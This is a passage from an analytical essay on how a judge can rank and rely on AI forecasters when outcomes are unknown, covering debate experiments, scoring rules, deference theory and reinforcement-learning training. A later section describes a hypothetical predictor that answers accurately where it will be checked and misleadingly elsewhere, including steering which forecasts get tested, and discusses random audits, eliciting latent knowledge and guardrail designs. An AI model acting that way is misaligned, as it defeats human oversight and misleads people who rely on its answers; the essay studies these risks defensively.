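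Experiments with people suggest that the judge's expectations matter as much as the rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite several studies with "some positive signs" that debate helps judges. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied judges who already knew which answer a generally reliable AI system had chosen. They gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and told them that the system was right most of the time, which was true for three questions in four.

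| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People after talking to the AI system, overall | 71% |
| Those who saw no prepared arguments | 69% |
| Those who first saw arguments for both answers | 73% |
| AI system alone | 75% |

Talking to the system helped people a lot, but they would have done better by accepting its first answer every time. Seeing both sides made no significant difference overall, though it did help on the questions the system had got wrong, where a judge is most needed. But people who saw both sides had a worse average Brier score, so it didn't make their probabilities more accurate.

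In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the system had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40 of these, they caught the system contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. This kind of informal consistency check seems to be one of the better things a weak judge can do in an argument.

In a second study, people researched the system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant had done better than either the assistant or people working alone. They concluded that the people had probably contributed facts the assistant didn't know, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

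A judge who wants to learn from a debate should not know which side the favoured forecaster is on. This is easy to arrange when the debaters are two copies of the same model, but hard when the judge has asked a famous forecaster for its opinion and is deciding whether to believe it.

### What each method assumes

Each of these methods needs an assumption to do the work of the missing outcome:

| Method | Assumption in place of an outcome | Who defeats it |
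|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Forecasters who know more contradict themselves less | C |
| Proxy and reciprocal scores | The crowd is right on average | A crowd that shares B's errors |
| Surprisingly popular answers | Only the well informed know that others disagree | A self-aware fringe |
| Peer prediction | Answers are related through evidence about the question | Two readers of one horoscope |
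| Debate | The truth is easier to defend than a falsehood | A debater who hides the flaw |

The assumption behind consistency checks is the least reliable basis for ranking, since C violates it without trying to. But a failed check is the only result in this list that proves something by itself. Peer prediction has the best evidence of working when the judge knows far less than the participants. It requires the participants to be independent, which a judge can at least investigate. The judge has the hardest task in debate, having to follow the last step of the argument and judge correctly whether it holds.

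The evidence that any of these methods tracks accuracy comes from questions with known answers. A judge who applies one to open questions has to assume that it works equally well there, which is another form of the transfer premise. The methods can still help a judge who could rank the forecasters on settled questions, because those questions may not test the knowledge that matters for the open ones. For example, a record of forecasting tomorrow's rain doesn't show how well forecaster E can use ocean temperatures to predict next summer's rain. If a second forecaster also had ocean data, peer prediction on the summer questions would give E a positive score before anyone knew the outcomes, while A, who says 50% to all of them, would score zero.

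The judge can combine the two approaches by letting only forecasters with good records onto the panel and then scoring them against each other on the open questions. This keeps out people who forecast from horoscopes, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that good forecasters share. For example, top forecasters gave 5% on a question about the Millennium Prize problems. If the judge had scored forecasts against that number, anyone who agreed would have had a perfect Brier score of 0, and someone who said 30% would have had 0.06. Scored against the actual outcome, the 30% forecast was better, with a Brier score of 0.49 compared with 0.90 for the 5% forecast.

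## From ranking a predictor to relying on it

A judge who ranks A above B still has to decide, when A says 80%, whether to copy the number, adjust it, or use it only for some decisions. The overconfident expert, for example, beat B on the Brier score, but a farmer with 5-euro covers lost money by taking the expert's 1% forecast at face value.

### Treating a forecaster as an expert

The simplest kind of reliance is complete deference. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the example of his local weather forecaster. He treats her as an *expert* if, for every probability x,

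P(rain | she says x) = x,

and the same holds for her other forecasts about the weather. People already treat objective chance like this. Someone who knows only that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident of heads. This rule is called the Principal Principle, and Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, describes it as the central principle relating chance to rational belief.

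Calibration is a reason to treat a forecaster the same way. Roussos (2020) points out in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* that if the judge expects a calibrated forecaster to stay calibrated, each forecast works as a signal of the chance. A judge with no information of its own should therefore adopt A's 80%.

Elga stresses that deference has two parts, trust in the forecaster's information and trust in her judgment. Someone who relies on a weather forecaster shouldn't trust her judgment if she is drunk. If he has secretly been seeding the clouds, he has information that she lacks. When she says there is a 5% chance of rain, he should instead adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser treated this way a *guru*.

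The judge can be in the same position with A. Suppose the judge has a weak clue that is right 60% of the time and whose mistakes have nothing to do with A's. Alone, the clue would give a Brier score of 0.24, the same as B's. But A already knows everything relevant in B's signal, and it doesn't know this clue. When A says 80%, the odds are 4 to 1. If the clue agrees, they rise to 6 to 1, or 86%, and if it disagrees, they fall to 2.7 to 1, or 73%. By adjusting A's forecasts this way, the judge expects a score of 0.156, slightly better than A's 0.160. If the clue is worthless, the same adjustments produce a score of 0.164, a loss about as large as the gain the judge expected.

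Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right. If his forecaster were confident of snow, he would believe her, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. This is sensible with human forecasters but awkward with a predictor that knows far more than the judge, because the judge most needs its surprising forecasts. When top forecasters put AI's chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem at 5%, a judge might have dismissed a forecast of 60% as crazy.

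Astral Codex Ten's author asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. The author, whose movement is working for such a treaty, decided that the question was outside the range these systems are good at, and admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time their forecasts conflicted with his worldview. He may be right, since their track records come from simpler, shorter-range questions. But a judge that defers only to forecasts it already finds plausible will learn little from a better forecaster.

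### Two experts at once

A judge may want to defer to two predictors and, when their forecasts a and b disagree, believe the weighted average wa + (1 − w)b, with w between 0 and 1. Gallow (2018), in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, proves that this plan is inconsistent if w is fixed.

1. If the judge treats the first forecaster as an expert, its average belief given a must be a. That is possible only if the average of b given a is also a.
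2. By the same reasoning, the average of a given b is b.
3. The averages of ab, a² and b² must then all be equal, so the average of (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b² is zero.

The two forecasters would therefore never disagree. *Deference and Infinite Frames* (Weatherson, 2026) shows that a compromise can be consistent if the weights vary and the forecasts can take infinitely many values. In its example, one expert knows more than the other, but the listener doesn't know which. The more extreme forecast gets more weight because it probably comes from the better informed expert. With real predictors, the judge can avoid guessing the weights by recording how often events happen for each pair of forecasts, as it did with P and Q.

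### Experts who doubt themselves

An expert may also be less than certain that its own opinions are the ones to defer to. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such an expert *modest*.

The simple rule fails when the best adviser is modest, meaning unsure of being the best adviser. Suppose the best adviser is either Ann or Ben. If it is Ann, she is 90% sure that it is her. If it is Ben, he is 80% sure that it is him. Someone who learns that the best adviser is 90% sure it is Ann can be certain that it is Ann, and so can't adopt her 90%. Yet someone who is split 50–50 would still let the best adviser bet on the question for them, because the best adviser, whichever of the two it is, thinks the true answer is more likely than not.

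One repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. In a modified version of the example, the best adviser, whoever it is, is 80% sure that the *other* person is the best adviser. This adviser would become certain of the truth on learning it, so it satisfies the repaired rule. But anyone who let this adviser bet for them on who the best adviser is would lose every time.

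They propose instead that deferring to an expert means preferring the expert's opinions to one's own for making any decision. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call *total trust*. For every uncertain quantity X and every number t,

expected X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, ≥ t.

They also prove that you totally trust an expert's estimate of a quantity exactly when you expect it to be more accurate than your own on every suitable proper score (unless you are sure the two estimates are the same). For a yes-or-no event, total trust means that, for every threshold t, your probability for the event is at least t if you learn that the forecast is at least t, and at most t if you learn that it is at most t. This amounts to the comparison at every threshold in a Murphy diagram, with your own opinion as the rival forecast.

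The word "every" is important. Dorst and colleagues give a case in which someone expects an expert to have a better Brier score on every question but shouldn't defer to it. In terms of frost, it goes like this:

| Forecast | Share of nights | Frost comes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | half | 80% of the time |
| 40% | half | never |

Frost comes on 40% of nights, so a judge who knows only that has a Brier score of 0.24. The forecaster scores 0.165, so it ranks first. But a farmer whose covers cost 85 euros a night would spend an average of 42.50 euros a night if he copied the forecaster, because he would cover on half of all nights. If he ignored it, he would never cover and would lose an average of 40 euros a night. Rather than copy or ignore the forecaster, he should read its "90%" as 80% and its "40%" as 0%. These adjusted forecasts have a Brier score of 0.08, and no farmer does worse on average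 by using them than by using the judge's own opinion.

A judge can use settled questions to make this kind of adjustment. But the theorem is about what the judge *expects*, so it can't give a reason to trust a forecaster on questions unlike those in the record. Weatherson adds that recent results about deference, including this one, don't generally extend to cases with infinitely many possibilities.

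### Training on outcomes

Developers can use the same record to improve an AI predictor. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries different answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn more reward. For forecasting, the reward can be a proper score on a settled question.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, cite two studies from that year in which such training improved forecasts, and argue that it is time to do it on a large scale. They also describe three obstacles. Outcomes are noisy and similar events are rare. Developers can't use questions whose answers the model already knows. And a model can earn reward on a yes-or-no question without reasoning well, which is much harder to do on a mathematics problem. Lee and colleagues suggest adding other rewards to address the last obstacle. But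 if those rewards depend on a grader's opinion of the reasoning, the model has an incentive to learn what the grader likes, as M did with the judge's newspaper.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, studied the noise that comes from scoring forecasts on single outcomes. If the question is whether a die will show a six, a forecast of 0% outscores the correct 1/6 five times out of six, although its expected Brier score is worse (0.167 against 0.139). Levy trained a small model in three ways on school mathematics problems with answers from 25 to 75. Levy rewarded the first version based on the right answer. For the second, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew a yes or no at random with that probability, and based the reward only on the result. Levy rewarded the third only for formatting its answers correctly. The second version ended up closer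 to the first in one run and closer to the third in another.

Part of the difficulty may come from the training method, called GRPO. The model answers the same question many times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, then divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Say an event has a 60% chance and the answers cluster tightly around 60%. Under the plain Brier score, a yes pushes the forecast up with a strength of 0.8 and a no pushes it down with a strength of 1.2. Since yes happens 60% of the time, the average pushes are

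0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 up, and 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 down,

so the forecast stays where it is. Dividing by the spread makes the two pushes equally strong. The more frequent one then wins, and the forecast drifts towards 100%. A developer can therefore start with a proper score and still reward exaggeration.

Levy's main experiment avoided the noise by treating market prices as the right answers. After training on 512 busy questions from the prediction market Polymarket, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters gave forecasts closer to the market's than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. But D, who copies public forecasts, would have scored perfectly on this measure, so closeness to the price can't show that a model knows anything the market doesn't.

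Whether the target is a price or an outcome, training rewards accuracy only on the questions it scores. The total reward is a sum over those questions, so it doesn't fall if training makes the answers to other questions worse. Training may still improve those answers, because the same network produces them.

### A perfect record and misleading answers

Imagine a predictor S that has A's signal. On questions the judge will check, S says 80% or 20%, just as A does. On the rest it says whatever serves some other purpose. Its record is identical to A's. The argument that this could happen with a real AI system has four premises:

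1. The judge checks only some of the predictor's answers.
2. The predictor can tell which ones. A question about next week's share prices will obviously settle, and a question about what a rejected policy would have done will not.
3. The predictor can answer the two kinds of question differently.
4. Something leads it to do so.

The first premise is true of any practical system, and a capable model could easily satisfy the second and third. Together, these three show that a predictor can have a perfect record and still give misleading answers elsewhere. The conclusion that it *will* mislead also requires the fourth premise, which is the most disputed.

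A predictor can be accurate on questions that will be checked and unreliable on the rest without having a secret plan. Suppose developers train a model on outcomes where they have them and on people's ratings where they don't. They have then rewarded accuracy on the first kind of question and agreeable answers on the second. However, a predictor that answers everything by the same method is simpler than one that first works out whether anybody will check, and training may favour the simpler one. This is a reasonable hope, but the predictor's record can't confirm it, because both kinds of predictor would have the same record.

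S has the skill but doesn't use it, so this problem differs from a failure of the transfer premise, in which a forecaster's skill doesn't carry over to new questions. The problem also differs from deliberate underperformance, because S never scores badly.

An adviser may influence which of its answers the judge can check. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies a decision-maker who asks an expert for a recommendation and a prediction, follows the recommendation, and then sees only that option's outcome. S can therefore keep a forecast from being tested by recommending against the action the forecast is about.

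### Checking at random

The obvious reply is to challenge the second premise. The judge collects all the forecasts and only then picks some at random to check, perhaps by paying for a thorough investigation. If it scales up the scores of the checked answers, as the city did with its speed limits, the expected reward is the same as if it checked everything. S then can't raise its expected score by treating some questions differently.

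The judge can also use random checks to detect a predictor that is already misleading it. If S reverses its forecasts on 5% of the questions the judge draws from, its expected score on a random sample rises from 0.16 to 0.178. The judge needs about 1,100 checks to detect this with the same error rates as in earlier examples. If S reverses 20% of its forecasts, about 80 checks are enough.

This leaves two gaps. Some questions can't be settled at all, so the judge can't include them in the draw, and S may be able to recognise them. Random checks are also poor at catching rare deceptions. If S misleads on one answer out of 10,000 and the judge checks 1,000, the judge has a 90% chance of never checking that answer. One answer could matter more than all the others if it concerns, say, whether a new weapon is safe to test.

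### Settling some questions late

A judge can also keep S's answers to questions that seem impossible to check, then score them if the truth ever becomes known. A government may open its archives, or a new instrument may measure what nobody could measure before. S therefore can't be sure that a misleading answer will go undetected.

But the score may arrive long after somebody has acted on the answer. By then the developers may have replaced S, in which case the penalty would not affect it. The judge would also have to weight these scores heavily to make up for how few questions settle, which requires knowing how likely each one was to settle. Questions about what would have happened under a rejected policy will mostly never settle.

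### Asking an independent rival

A rival predictor can help even when the outcome will never be known. If S gives a misleading answer and its rival gives an honest one, the two will disagree, and the judge will know where to investigate. Someone who wants to mislead the judge would have to ensure that the rival gives the same false answer.

The judge can't tell from disagreement which predictor is right, though, and agreement is reassuring only if the predictors are independent. Astral Codex Ten asked two companies' AI forecasters whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. According to the post, such systems are usually well-known models like ChatGPT or Claude with a program that guides their research. Two of them may therefore share a model and its mistakes, so the human's answer may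 be the most useful confirmation. Shared mistakes can also mislead a judge who uses peer prediction.

Rivals can also share an incentive. If two companies both train their predictors to please users on questions without outcomes, the predictors may give the same pleasing answer without any coordination.

### Eliciting what the model knows

Three groups of researchers have proposed ways to get trustworthy answers from a predictor on questions people can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, start from the idea that the predictor may already represent the truth internally. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and forecasts what the security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the system can forecast the video perfectly while everyone who watches the video is fooled. But to forecast the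 video correctly, the system may have had to represent the theft.

They want to train a *reporter* that takes the predictor's internal calculations and outputs whether the diamond is still there. People can train it only on cases where they know the answer. A reporter that honestly translates the calculations will do well on those cases, but so will one that predicts what a human watching the video would believe. The second reporter is M again, and it goes wrong exactly when people are fooled. Christiano and his co-authors considered many ways to favour the honest reporter and described a situation in which each could fail.

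One criticism is that this standard is too strict, because a method that could fail in an imagined worst case might work well in practice. Another is that the predictor may have no internal counterpart to a human idea such as "the diamond is still there".

Attempts to find such counterparts have had mixed results. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked inside language models for a feature that behaves like truth, in that its values for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) replied in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that many other features have this property. In their tests, the method sometimes found the opinion of a character in the text instead of the right answer. C passed the consistency checks for a similar reason.

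### Asking a predictor about other worlds

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose relying on a language model's predictions. If the model predicts which text would appear in given circumstances, people can describe circumstances that would produce useful text and read the prediction. For example, they might ask for the paper that a team of excellent researchers would write after years of work on a safety problem.

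Hubinger and his co-authors themselves identify a serious danger, which is that an accurate prediction may still be harmful. Suppose human researchers have a 1% chance of producing a certain breakthrough by some date and AI systems have a 9% chance. If the model predicts a paper announcing the breakthrough, there is a 90% chance that it is imitating an AI author, and that AI may have bad intentions. The danger grows as people ask for more impressive papers. Hubinger and his co-authors suggest describing to the model circumstances in which advanced AI is unlikely, and not asking for work too far beyond human ability.

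Selective accuracy, where a model predicts some things well and others badly, is a further problem for this approach. Nobody will ever see the paper that the imaginary team would have written, so no outcome can show whether the model predicted it well. A model further trained to please people or complete tasks may also no longer answer as a predictor, even if its forecasts of real events are still excellent.

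### Building a predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes to prevent the fourth premise from becoming true by building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part generates theories that could account for the data, another answers questions by weighing those theories, and both track their uncertainty. This system would answer questions the same way whether or not anyone could check its answers, because it would have no goal that a misleading answer could serve.

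This design is attractive, but its promise of honest answers depends on how closely real training approaches the ideal. A trained network only approximates the right weighing of theories, and its developers can measure its errors only on questions with known answers. People could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, had already argued that economic competition favours systems that act, because they are more useful and can choose what to learn from.

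Bengio and his co-authors also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes serious harm and block the action if the chance were too high. But if it blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have been harmful. The judge could normally solve this by letting a few blocked actions through at random, but that is too dangerous when the forecast is of a catastrophe.
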